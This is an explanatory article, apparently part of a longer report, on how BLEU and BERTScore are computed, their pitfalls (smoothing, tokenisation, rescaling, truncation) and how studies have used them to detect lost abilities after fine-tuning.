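If the program counts every zero as a tenth of a match instead, the score is 0.05. If it adds one to both the matches and the totals for every sequence longer than one word, the score is 0.18, and the reversed answer's score rises from 0.66 to 0.70. When scores are this low, the smoothing method can affect the score more than the answer does, so a BLEU score for a single answer is hard to interpret unless the researcher names the method.

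BLEU can also give a very short answer a score of zero even when it matches the reference perfectly. If the reference and the model's answer are both "Paris", for example, there are no pairs of words to count. SacreBLEU has an option called effective order that leaves out sequences longer than the answer. It is off by default, and the program displays a warning when a user scores a single answer without it.

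Smoothing makes single scores usable but not reliable. Chen and Cherry compared seven smoothing methods on pairs of translations of the same sentence, where a person had judged which translation was better. All seven improved on plain BLEU. For translations into English, their correlations imply that plain BLEU agreed with the person on about 58% of the pairs and the best smoothing method on about 62%, where chance would give 50%. Researchers still apply smoothed BLEU to single answers. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did so with chatbot answers in *BLEUBERI*, and found that neither the precisions nor the brevity penalty agreed well with people's preferences on its own.

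### Tokenisation and SacreBLEU

BLEU counts tokens, so its score depends on how a program splits the text into them. Suppose the reversed answer and its reference both end in a full stop. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "patients." as one token, and the score stays at 0.66. If the program treats the full stop as a separate token, the two texts share one more token and three more sequences, and the score rises to 0.71, although the answer is just as wrong.

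*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that such details made published results impossible to compare. Post reported BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, as most researchers now do, whereas Papineni and colleagues used 0 to 1. On the newer scale, the reversed answer scores 66. A BLEU score is not a percentage of correct answers on either scale. Post took one system's translations and computed BLEU with three common ways of preparing the text. The scores differed by about 1 point on average and by 1.8 points for German to English, which was more than the improvement many papers reported. Ignoring capital letters, as the original BLEU did, raised one of the German-to-English scores from 33.0 to 34.2. Post could not be certain which settings the researchers had used in four of seven well-known papers.

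The main cause was that researchers prepared the reference translations themselves. Many translation systems of the time replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who accidentally did the same to the references would create extra matches. In Post's test, this raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post had also made a mistake of this general kind, which shifted scores by half a point.

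Post therefore released SacreBLEU, which takes ordinary text and tokenises the answers and references in the same way. It downloads the standard translation test sets, so users never need to edit the references. With each score, it prints a short line recording the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the program's version. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a faster program for scoring single answers during training, but still treats SacreBLEU as the standard for published results.

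SacreBLEU reports its settings, but the user still has to choose suitable ones. Its default tokeniser splits text largely at spaces and punctuation, but Japanese does not put spaces between words. In an example from its documentation, the same Japanese translations score 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. SacreBLEU does not detect the language of the answers, so a multilingual retention suite needs the right setting for each language.

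The default tokeniser can also make a score too high. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". The tokeniser splits off the asterisks, BLEU counts them as matching tokens, and the output scores 25.6. With each label kept whole, the same output scores 10.2.

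## How is a BERTScore computed?

BERTScore uses a language model, originally Google's BERT, to measure how similar each word in one text is to the words in the other. "Imported" can therefore count as a close match for "foreign", whereas BLEU treats synonyms as mismatches. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates BLEU's problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats "people like" and the second repeats only "cars".

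### A vector for each token in its context

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a token. Older methods such as Word2Vec gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. BERT computes a new vector, called a contextual embedding, for each occurrence of a token. It starts with a fixed vector for the token and passes it through a stack of layers that each mix in information from the surrounding tokens. After a few layers, "bank" has one vector in "the bank raised its rates" and another in "the boat reached the bank".

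BERT learns by predicting hidden words in text. Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors, which is why the vectors for "foreign" and "imported" are close when either word comes before "cars".

A word's vector depends heavily on its context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a single fixed vector for each word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors in BERT and two other models. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable, even though the meanings of these words hardly change between sentences. When a word appears in both the answer and the reference, its two vectors usually have a similarity below 1 because the surrounding words differ.

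The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### From similarities to a score

The program embeds the answer and the reference separately, then computes the cosine similarity between every token of one and every token of the other. Suppose the reference has three tokens, the answer has two, and the similarities are these:

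| | Answer token 1 | Answer token 2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens, and precision is the average for the answer tokens:

$$R = \frac{0.9+0.8+0.6}{3} \approx 0.767, \qquad P = \frac{0.9+0.8}{2} = 0.85.$$

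The usual BERTScore is F1, which combines the two and is closer to the smaller one:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.806.$$

In general, for a reference with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j).$$

The two averages, recall and precision, are sensitive to different faults. Zhang and colleagues tested them on shortened texts that people had rated for grammar and for how well they preserved the original meaning. Recall correlated more strongly than precision with the meaning ratings (0.64 versus 0.36), but less strongly with the grammar ratings (0.29 versus 0.47).

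Several tokens can match the same token, as reference tokens 2 and 3 do here, and BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. If the answer repeated its first token and the copy had the same similarities, precision would rise to 0.867 and recall would stay the same. In practice, the copy's vector would differ somewhat because its position and neighbours would be different. Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting how much each token can be matched, but this brought no consistent improvement.

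When there are several references, the program scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this for peer reviews written by language models. An answer therefore can't get combined credit for matching the opening of one reference and the ending of another, as it can in BLEU. The score for a test set is the average of its answers' scores, which isn't true of corpus BLEU.

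### The model, the layer and the weights

A BERTScore depends on which model supplies the vectors and which of its layers they come from. Zhang and colleagues chose each model's layer by comparing the resulting scores with people's ratings of translations from a 2016 competition. The last layers did clearly worse than the middle ones. The best layer was the 9th of 12 for one BERT model, the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large (a successor to BERT), and the 7th of 24 for a large model called XLNet.

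RoBERTa-large with layer 17 became the default for English, but the developers recommend DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli on *BERTScore*'s PyPI page because its scores agree better with human ratings. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) uses layer 40 of the DeBERTa model, while *Beyond Imitation* uses RoBERTa-large. Scores from different models are on different scales, so a BERTScore of 0.90 in one study may be worse than 0.85 in another. The same problem can arise within a multilingual retention suite, because the program has separate default models for English, Chinese and Turkish, and uses a multilingual BERT for most other languages.

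The program can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token $w$ is its inverse document frequency (idf),

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log(\text{share of the reference texts that contain } w).$$

Suppose the test set has 100 references, and the three reference tokens in the matrix occur in 100, 50 and 2 of them. Apart from a small correction for unseen tokens, their weights are 0, 0.69 and 3.91. Recall becomes

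$$\frac{0 \times 0.9 + 0.69 \times 0.8 + 3.91 \times 0.6}{0 + 0.69 + 3.91} \approx 0.63,$$

down from 0.767, because the rarest token has the worst match. This sounds like an obvious improvement, since rare words often carry the content, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helped with image captions and made no consistent difference for translations. It is off by default. The weights are also unreliable when there are few references, as in a small retention suite.

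With each result, the program prints a code that records the model, layer, weighting and software versions. Its developers took this idea from SacreBLEU.

### Rescaling

In theory a cosine can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but raw BERTScores usually fall in a narrow band near the top. An earlier version of PyPI's *BERTScore* page acknowledges that, with RoBERTa models, good and bad examples get very similar scores. The developers therefore added an option that rescales the score:

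$$F_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}.$$

Here $b$ is the average raw score for pairs of unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for each model and language from a million random pairs of web sentences. If $b = 0.83$, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.12 and a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.29.

This value of $b$ is realistic. The developers' documentation reports a raw F1 of 0.959333 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759045 for the same example. Solving the formula for $b$ gives about 0.831 for the default English model. A raw score of 0.83 therefore means the answer is no more similar to its reference than two random sentences are to each other.

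Suppose that a model's raw score falls from 0.88 to 0.85 after fine-tuning. The model has retained 97% of its raw score but only 40% of its rescaled score. Neither figure is a percentage of ability, but the first obscures how much of the score's margin above the baseline was lost. Rescaling multiplies every difference by about six, including those due to chance, so it does not make the fall more certain. It also leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

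Unrelated sentences score so high partly because, as Ethayarajh found, the vectors in these models all point in roughly similar directions, so even random words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few of the numbers in each vector. In the last layer of a smaller RoBERTa model, two random tokens had an average similarity of about 0.75, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for two sets of static embeddings. One number out of 768 accounted for two thirds of that similarity. BERTScore raises the scores of unrelated sentences further because it uses the best match for each token, not the average one.

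Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these few numbers account for much of the variation in similarity and are related to a token's position and to punctuation. If the layer that BERTScore uses behaves the same way, part of the score reflects the position of words rather than their meaning. Rescaling does not correct this, because it only shifts and stretches the final score.

Many studies still report raw BERTScores. Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, fine-tuned a Llama model to write emergency warnings in five languages. At the setting with the least randomness in word choice, fine-tuning raised its BLEU score from 0.056 to 0.177 and its BERTScore from 0.892 to 0.916. That BERTScore gain covers 40% of the range they observed, since every BERTScore in their main comparison, tuned or untuned, lay between 0.865 and 0.925. They could not rescale the scores because no baseline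 existed for Bulgarian or Greek. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale across 32 configurations, while scores from LLM judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

### Long answers

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, so the BERTScore program cuts off any text after the first 510 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. If a model writes 800 words and starts to ramble or contradict itself after the first 500, those faults don't affect its BERTScore. This is a serious weakness when checking fine-tuned models, which may reason at length before they reach an answer.

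The cut affects ordinary documents too. In one of the datasets in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023), 31% of the summaries were longer than 512 tokens. The researchers split long texts into overlapping windows, embedded each window separately and joined the results. *HOLogicBench* (2026) uses a similar method with ModernBERT, a newer model, and windows of 8,192 tokens. It counts the tokens in each overlap once and matches tokens across both full texts.

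Even with windows, scores for long texts are hard to interpret. BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, and a longer text has more candidates, so unrelated essays will probably score higher than unrelated sentences. The published baselines were computed from sentences, so a rescaled score of 0.2 may mean less for an essay than for a single sentence.

### The original evidence

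Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on data from WMT18, the 2018 edition of an annual translation competition. The data cover 149 translation systems and seven languages, each paired with English in both directions, and include human ratings of both systems and single sentences. The table shows some of BERTScore's correlations with those ratings. The single-sentence figures are Kendall correlations, which depend on how often the score and the human ratings agree about which of two translations is better.

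| Translation | Number of systems | Systems: BLEU | Systems: BERTScore | Sentences: BLEU | Sentences: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Finnish to English | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Chinese to English | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |
| Turkish to English | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| English to German | 16 | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.620 | 0.728 |

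For whole systems, BLEU's correlation was already so close to 1 that there was little room for improvement. BERTScore did worse than BLEU on Turkish, but that result rests on only five systems. Zhang and colleagues also built 10,000 artificial systems by picking one of the real systems' translations at random for each sentence. On these, the correlation for Turkish to English was 0.760 for BERTScore and 0.586 for BLEU.

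The case for BERTScore is stronger for single sentences, where it beat BLEU in all 14 translation directions, but the gain is modest. For German to English, the correlations imply that BLEU agreed with people on about 71% of the pairs and BERTScore on about 78%. For Chinese to English, the figures are 59% and 63%.

Neither score distinguished similar systems well. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 of the artificial systems at a time. For German to English, the system with the highest BERTScore was also the one people rated best in 82% of the draws, compared with 80% for BLEU. For Czech to English, the figures were only 17.5% for BERTScore and 13.4% for BLEU.

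The second test used image captions from 12 systems in a 2015 competition, with about five reference captions for each image. Human judges had determined what share of each system's captions were at least as good as a person's. BLEU had almost no correlation with this share (−0.02). BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.92 with extra weight on rare words. F1, which is generally recommended and which most researchers report, reached only 0.32, and precision's correlation was slightly negative.

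BERTScore has performed well at evaluating translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that raters based on large language models were best at comparing whole translation systems. But for single passages, BERTScore and two other reference-based scores took the top three places, a result the researchers call surprising.

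All of this evidence concerns tasks in which the source determines most of the content. A translation has to convey the meaning of the original sentence, and a caption has to describe the picture, so two good answers are short and close in meaning. An open-ended request determines much less of its answer, so high correlations on translations do not show that BERTScore can rank answers to such requests.

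### Paraphrase and truth

BERTScore can credit a paraphrase because a match need not be exact and can come from anywhere in the other text. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from closest to least close to their references, using human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU separately. In one pair, a company is closing 60 "outlets across the country" in the reference and 60 "stores nationwide" in the translation. This pair ranked 38th by human rating, 125th by BERTScore and 530th by BLEU.

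The formula uses only the vectors of the two texts, not the user's question or any facts about the world, so a false statement lowers the score only to the extent that it changes the vectors. "Raises" and "lowers" both fit before "blood pressure", so a model trained to fill gaps may well give them similar vectors. If their similarity is 0.8 and the other eight words in the reversed drug-trial answer match perfectly, the raw score is 0.98, or 0.87 after rescaling, even though the answer states the opposite of the truth.

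Similar errors occur in the 560 translations. In one, poor knowledge of English holds job seekers back, where the reference has "German". People ranked this translation 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation, "In fact, several variables play a role", is a faithful version of "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play". People ranked it 30th, but BERTScore ranked it 446th, far below the translation that names the wrong language.

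## How have these scores been used to check for lost abilities?

An overlap score can reveal forgetting only if the researcher picks suitable texts to compare. Published studies differ in which tasks they score and where the reference answers come from, and some designs could not detect a loss of general ability however large it was.

### An old task, scored before and after

The most direct way to check for lost abilities is to score a model on a task it could already do, before and after fine-tuning, using the same references. This was a natural choice in machine translation, where BLEU was already the standard score. Translation systems trained on general text often handle specialised text badly, so developers train them further on specialised text such as patents. Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine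 Translation*, measured how much worse this makes the systems at translating general text. They trained systems on hundreds of millions of words of general text, including news and film subtitles, and then fine-tuned them on patent abstracts with between 0.8 and 3.2 million English words. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores on general text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Translation | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with EWC |
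|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cost the systems between 64% and 85% of their scores. The last column is for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss:

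$$L = L_{\text{patents}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{start}})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how strongly general translation depends on weight $w_i$, so training can still change the unimportant weights freely. EWC recovered more than half of the lost BLEU in every translation direction, and the systems translated patents no worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

BLEU suits this case because it covers almost everything the systems could do. They were small networks that only translated from one language into another. Translation is only one of a large language model's many abilities, so a stable BLEU score doesn't show whether the others have declined.

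A large fall in BLEU also doesn't show what caused it. *Continual Learning of Neural Machine Translation within Low Forgetting Risk Regions* (2022) describes a multilingual system that the researchers fine-tuned on specialised text with English as the only target language. Afterwards, the system produced English even when it was supposed to translate from English into another language. An English sentence shares almost no words with a German reference, so the score would be about as low if the system had forgotten German altogether. The researchers found the cause by looking at the output.

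BLEU on the old task can also guide training. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020), the researchers fine-tuned a translation system on a very small handmade set of gender-balanced sentences. When performance on the original validation text dropped, they applied EWC and chose its strength $\lambda$ by the BLEU score on that text. This lets researchers detect forgetting early enough to prevent it, but the validation text can no longer serve as an independent test because they used it to choose $\lambda$.

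Ouyang and colleagues used 1,500 French sentences and their English translations to test GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning. The table gives BLEU scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | 15 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.92 | 39.93 |
| After SFT | 36.90 | 35.07 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 24.16 | 26.58 |
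| The same, with pretraining text mixed in | 34.28 | 36.76 |

Reinforcement learning caused most of the loss. Mixing in pretraining text, a form of replay, recovered about 70% of the total loss. The scores have no error bars because the researchers' software did not report them. However, SFT lowered BLEU at all three model sizes they tested, with and without examples in the prompt, which suggests that the two points lost in SFT were not due to chance.

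It is less clear what the model lost. When the prompt contained no examples, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on all four tests that compare a short written answer or a translation with a stored one. BLEU fell by 38%, and F1 on the three reading-comprehension tests fell by 19% to 52%. On four tests with a fixed set of options, accuracy fell by 3.8 and 5.7 points on two and rose by 2.2 and 14.1 points on the others. The model may have learned to phrase its answers differently, which could lower both F1 and BLEU because they penalise extra or unexpected words. But this probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because adding the 15 examples, which show the model what form of answer to give, raised its BLEU by only 2.4 points. A few people could have settled the question by rating the translations.

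Not every overlap score fell. On summaries, ROUGE-L rose from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.227 after reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report the same figures for summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tracks the translation score throughout training. The researchers tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then trained it to give helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt and was trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell. A decline over many checkpoints is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two models.

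Plotting BLEU against the reward also allows a fair comparison of remedies, since almost any method can prevent forgetting by keeping the model from learning anything new. Averaging the weights from before and after the reward training gave a better trade-off between BLEU and reward than nearly all the alternatives, including LoRA and penalties on weight changes. Replaying pretraining text, in amounts up to four times the new data, still did worse than averaging on two of the three kinds of test.

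### A series of tasks

When a model learns several tasks in succession, researchers can score it again on the earlier tasks after each new one. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, did this with T0, a model already fine-tuned on 50 datasets of instructions and answers. They taught it eight new tasks in turn: simplifying sentences, writing headlines that contain a given word, writing haiku, answering questions about COVID-19, asking questions, replying with empathy, explaining a logical judgement, and writing tweets in the style of a named person. At each step, they also trained it on 1% of the data from every earlier task. They called the resulting model Continual-T0.

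They chose the score to fit the task. For simplification they used BLEU along with SARI, a score designed for that purpose, and for headlines they used ROUGE. For dialogue and explanations they used BERTScore, because they considered the range of correct answers too wide for counting shared n-grams. To put the scores on a common scale, they divided each one by the best score the model reached when they tuned it on that task alone:

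$$\text{relative score} = \frac{s_{\text{final}}}{s_{\text{best}}}.$$

By this measure, the model with 3 billion weights retained 98.0% of its best performance on average, and the one with 11 billion retained 99.8%.

The formula overstates retention because it leaves out the model's score before it learned the task. The next table compares its result with the share of the improvement that the smaller model kept, which is $(s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{start}})/(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{start}})$.

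| Task and score | Start | Best | Final | Final as share of best | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification, BLEU | 70.1 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 98% | 81% |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 33.6 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 94% | 61% |
| COVID-19 answers, BERTScore | 47.6 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 96% | 92% |
| Asking questions, BERTScore | 58.7 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 98% | 70% |
| Empathetic replies, BERTScore | 48.6 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 99% | 94% |

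Retention is still good on most rows, but the model lost more than a third of its improvement on headlines. The simple ratio can be misleading. After training with a competing method in the same study, the model's BERTScore for empathetic replies was 45.1, which is 81% of the best score but lower than before the model had learned the task. Scialom and colleagues also ran the whole series on a network that started from random weights. It barely learned to write, with a BLEU of 0.0 on simplification, but its BERTScore for empathetic replies was 28.1, half of the pretrained model's best score.

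Scialom and colleagues also counted how often a headline had the required word in the right place. This share rose from 32.2% to 81.0% with training and was still 77.5% at the end, so the model kept 93% of the improvement. Its headlines were now worded less like the stored ones, but it could still meet the new task's requirement.

The final scores also don't show changes during training. When the smaller model learned to ask questions, its BLEU on ASSET, the simplification test in the table, dropped from 79.7 to 65.2. This was lower than before the model had any simplification training, although the score later recovered. Over the same step, BLEU rose slightly on a second simplification test, taken from Wikipedia.

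Most of these figures concern tasks the model had just learned, not the general abilities it started with. To test those abilities, Scialom and colleagues measured accuracy on 12 datasets that were in neither T0's original training nor the replay. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 46.6% in the smaller model and from 65.6% to 64.4% in the larger one. In separate tests with one new task at a time, the model catastrophically forgot these abilities without replay, but 0.25% replay kept them almost stable.

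Lu, He and colleagues (2026) still include BLEU and ROUGE-L among their measures in *MSSR*. Their method replays old examples at lengthening intervals and favours those the model seems closest to forgetting. They trained models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. BLEU and ROUGE-L were meant for the instruction data, with each final score divided by the highest score from the same training run. This ratio also has a weakness, because a model that never learned a task and never got worse at it would score 100%.

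For the three stages, however, Lu and colleagues report accuracy on the two kinds of mathematics and on MMLU. Qwen2.5 7B scored 57.6% on MMLU without replay and 59.2% with the full method. An MMLU score is easier to interpret than BLEU, but it does not test whether the model still follows the general instructions it learned first.

### Only the task being tuned

Many fine-tuning studies report BLEU or BERTScore on the new task alone. As with the law firm's summaries, such a score cannot detect forgetting. Süalp and Rezaei (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, provide a clear illustration because they measured other abilities as well. They trained two models with seven billion weights on three of the tasks from Continual-T0, without replay, and tested general abilities after each. These are the results for one model after it learned to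 simplify sentences, with BLEU and ROUGE on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification, BLEU | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Simplification, ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Simplification, SARI | 38.46 | 39.94 |
| Reasoning, average score | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| Reading comprehension, accuracy | 37.1% | 32.5% |

BLEU rose sixfold while the model got worse at reasoning and reading. The increase is also weak evidence that the model got better at simplifying, because SARI, which checks which words the answer keeps, removes and adds relative to the original sentence, hardly changed. In the second model, BLEU rose from 0.05 to 0.27 while SARI fell from 41.93 to 40.77. Süalp and Rezaei conclude that the outputs had become more like the references on the surface without necessarily being better simplifications.

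They are less cautious about BERTScore. On the third task, asking questions, the first model's BERTScore rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which they take as a sign of healthier training with less overfitting. By then, the model's accuracy in reading comprehension had dropped to 31.4%. Guessing would give about 25% on these four-option questions, so it had lost nearly half of its margin over guessing.

An accuracy test can also fail to detect forgetting when a model starts at the level of guessing, because its score can hardly fall any further. The same model scored 25.3% on MMLU before training and 26.1% at the end. Süalp and Rezaei describe its knowledge as having improved, but MMLU questions also have four options, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

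A model can even lose part of an ability while its main score for that ability improves. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (Stap, Hasler and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 65 billion weights on translated sentences. The researchers measured overall quality with COMET instead of BLEU. COMET is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, and its scores generally improved. The researchers also separately tested several things the starting models could do that are difficult for ordinary translation systems.

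One ability tested was control of formality. German has formal and informal words for "you", and a language model can learn which to use from a few examples in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B used the informal forms correctly 98.2% of the time. After fine-tuning on only 18,000 examples, this fell to 86.2%, although its COMET score for German to English was still improving. Across the models, COMET and accuracy on formality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16.

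Another test used passages of about ten sentences, in which the right English pronoun depended on something earlier in the text. Falcon 40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% after the same amount of training. More fine-tuning data made both losses worse. Idioms were an exception, as their translations became less literal, or at least no more literal.

BLEU would probably not have detected the formality problem either. Changing the form of address alters only a few words in a sentence, and if most of the references are formal, a model that can no longer write informally may even score higher. Stap and colleagues suspect that informal German got worse by more because their training data was mostly formal.

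Mixing the translated pairs with an equal number of examples of ordinary text in one language reduced the losses. With translated pairs alone, LLaMA 7B lost up to 19.8 points of accuracy on formal German and 11 on informal German. With the mixture, it lost 2.5 and 0.7 points. Its average COMET score with the mixture was 0.818, compared with 0.815 for a model trained on the same number of examples, all of them translated pairs, so COMET alone would have given little reason to prefer the mixture.

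### General questions with stored answers

To check open-ended abilities more broadly, a researcher can collect general questions, store a good answer to each, and use BLEU or BERTScore to compare the model's answers with the stored ones before and after fine-tuning. This can in principle detect forgetting that a score on the tuned task can't, because the questions cover other abilities. In practice, that depends on how well the score reflects the quality of an answer.

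TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite people to repeat popular myths, has a version that uses BLEU in an unusual way. For each question, it stores several true answers and several false ones. The program finds the true answer and the false answer that are closest to the model's, and computes

$$d = \max_{\text{true}} \mathrm{BLEU} - \max_{\text{false}} \mathrm{BLEU}.$$

The answer counts as truthful if $d$ is positive. This works better than ordinary BLEU for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, because if a model becomes wordier, its similarity to both the true and the false answers falls, and the sign of $d$ often stays the same.

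The method can still fail when a true answer repeats the myth to deny it. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. Suppose the only stored answers are "coughing cannot stop a heart attack" (true) and "coughing can stop a heart attack" (false). If the model writes "there is no evidence that coughing can stop a heart attack", its BLEU score is 0.25 against the true answer and 0.46 against the false one, so the program marks it as untruthful. Storing more true answers makes this less likely, but no list can cover every way of denying a myth.

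Ouyang and colleagues scored TruthfulQA answers with models trained as judges instead of with BLEU. They scored each answer for both truth and informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. When the prompt told their six-billion-parameter model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 92.8% of its answers after reinforcement learning were true, but only 18.7% were both true and informative. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, so readers can't tell from the benchmark's name alone how a study scored the answers.

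Scialom and colleagues' results include a more direct test of BERTScore as a check on general abilities. They scored the model on all eight tasks at every stage, including those it had not learned yet. For tweets, they also trained a classifier to identify which of 20 well-known accounts a text resembled. The table shows the smaller model's scores as it learned its first three tasks, before any training on tweets or explanations.

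| Stage | Tweets: right author recognised | Tweets: BERTScore | Explanations: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 38.0 | 32.7 |
| After simplification | 50.8% | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| After headlines | 19.6% | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| After haiku | 65.6% | 44.5 | 39.0 |

After the model learned to write headlines, the classifier recognised the right author in fewer than half as many tweets as at the start. BERTScore was only 0.7 points below its starting value, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the model wrote tweets about as well as before. The model imitated the authors again after training on haiku, so it had not lost the ability. It may have been writing tweets as if they were headlines.

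The scores for explanations have the opposite problem. They rose by 20 points after the headline training and fell by 16 after the haiku training, with no training on explanations in between. If a researcher had used the headline model as the starting point, the second change would have looked like severe forgetting. These are single runs, and the larger model was much steadier on tweets. Still, the results show that a BERTScore can stay the same while an ability disappears from the output, and can change sharply for reasons largely unrelated to the ability.

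Many recent studies of forgetting avoid overlap scores and use tests that a program can mark as right or wrong. Harmon and colleagues used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues used MMLU, TruthfulQA, two tests of common sense and IFEval. After SFT on tool use, Qwen2.5 3B's score fell only from 65.5% to 64.4% on MMLU, but from 53.3% to 40.3% on IFEval. IFEval answers are free text, but they need no reference because a program checks only whether they follow the instructions.

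### The starting model's answers as references

A developer who has no stored answers can use the starting model's answers instead, by giving the starting and fine-tuned models the same prompts and computing BLEU or BERTScore between their answers. This takes little effort and works for any prompt, including real user requests. But the scores only measure how much the answers have changed, so they can't show whether the answers have become worse.

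Suppose the starting model made the mistake from the earlier example and wrote "the drug raises blood pressure in most adult patients". If the tuned model corrects "raises" to "lowers", its BLEU score against the starting model's output is 0.66. If it repeats the mistake, it scores 1. Correcting a mistake therefore lowers the score by as much as making a new one would.

These scores are easy to interpret only when the tuned model's answers are identical to the starting model's. If the two models write exactly the same answer on 95 of 100 prompts, the tuned model has not become worse on those 95, and a person needs to read only the other five. An answer that differs from the original can be worse even if it scores high.

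Most models choose their words with some randomness, so even the starting model will answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer should therefore have it answer every prompt twice and measure the BLEU between the two sets of answers. If that score is 0.35 and the tuned model's answers score 0.33 against the starting model's, there is little sign of change. If they score 0.10, the answers have clearly changed, and someone has to check whether they are worse.

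With randomness turned off, the starting model gives almost exactly the same answer each time. But when two words are about equally likely at the start of an answer, a tiny change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other, and everything after that word may differ. A developer with access to the models' probabilities can avoid this problem by computing the KL divergence on the same prompts, which changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. However, KL divergence also measures change rather than quality.

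## How well do overlap scores judge open-ended answers?

A check based on BLEU or BERTScore works only if answers become less similar to their references as they get worse. This is usually true of whole translation systems, but the evidence on open-ended answers conflicts. In a 2016 test on conversations, agreement between BLEU and human judgments was weak or absent. In a 2025 test on chatbot answers, BLEU matched users' judgments almost as often as a 27-billion-parameter reward model did.

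### Scrambled text and unusual systems

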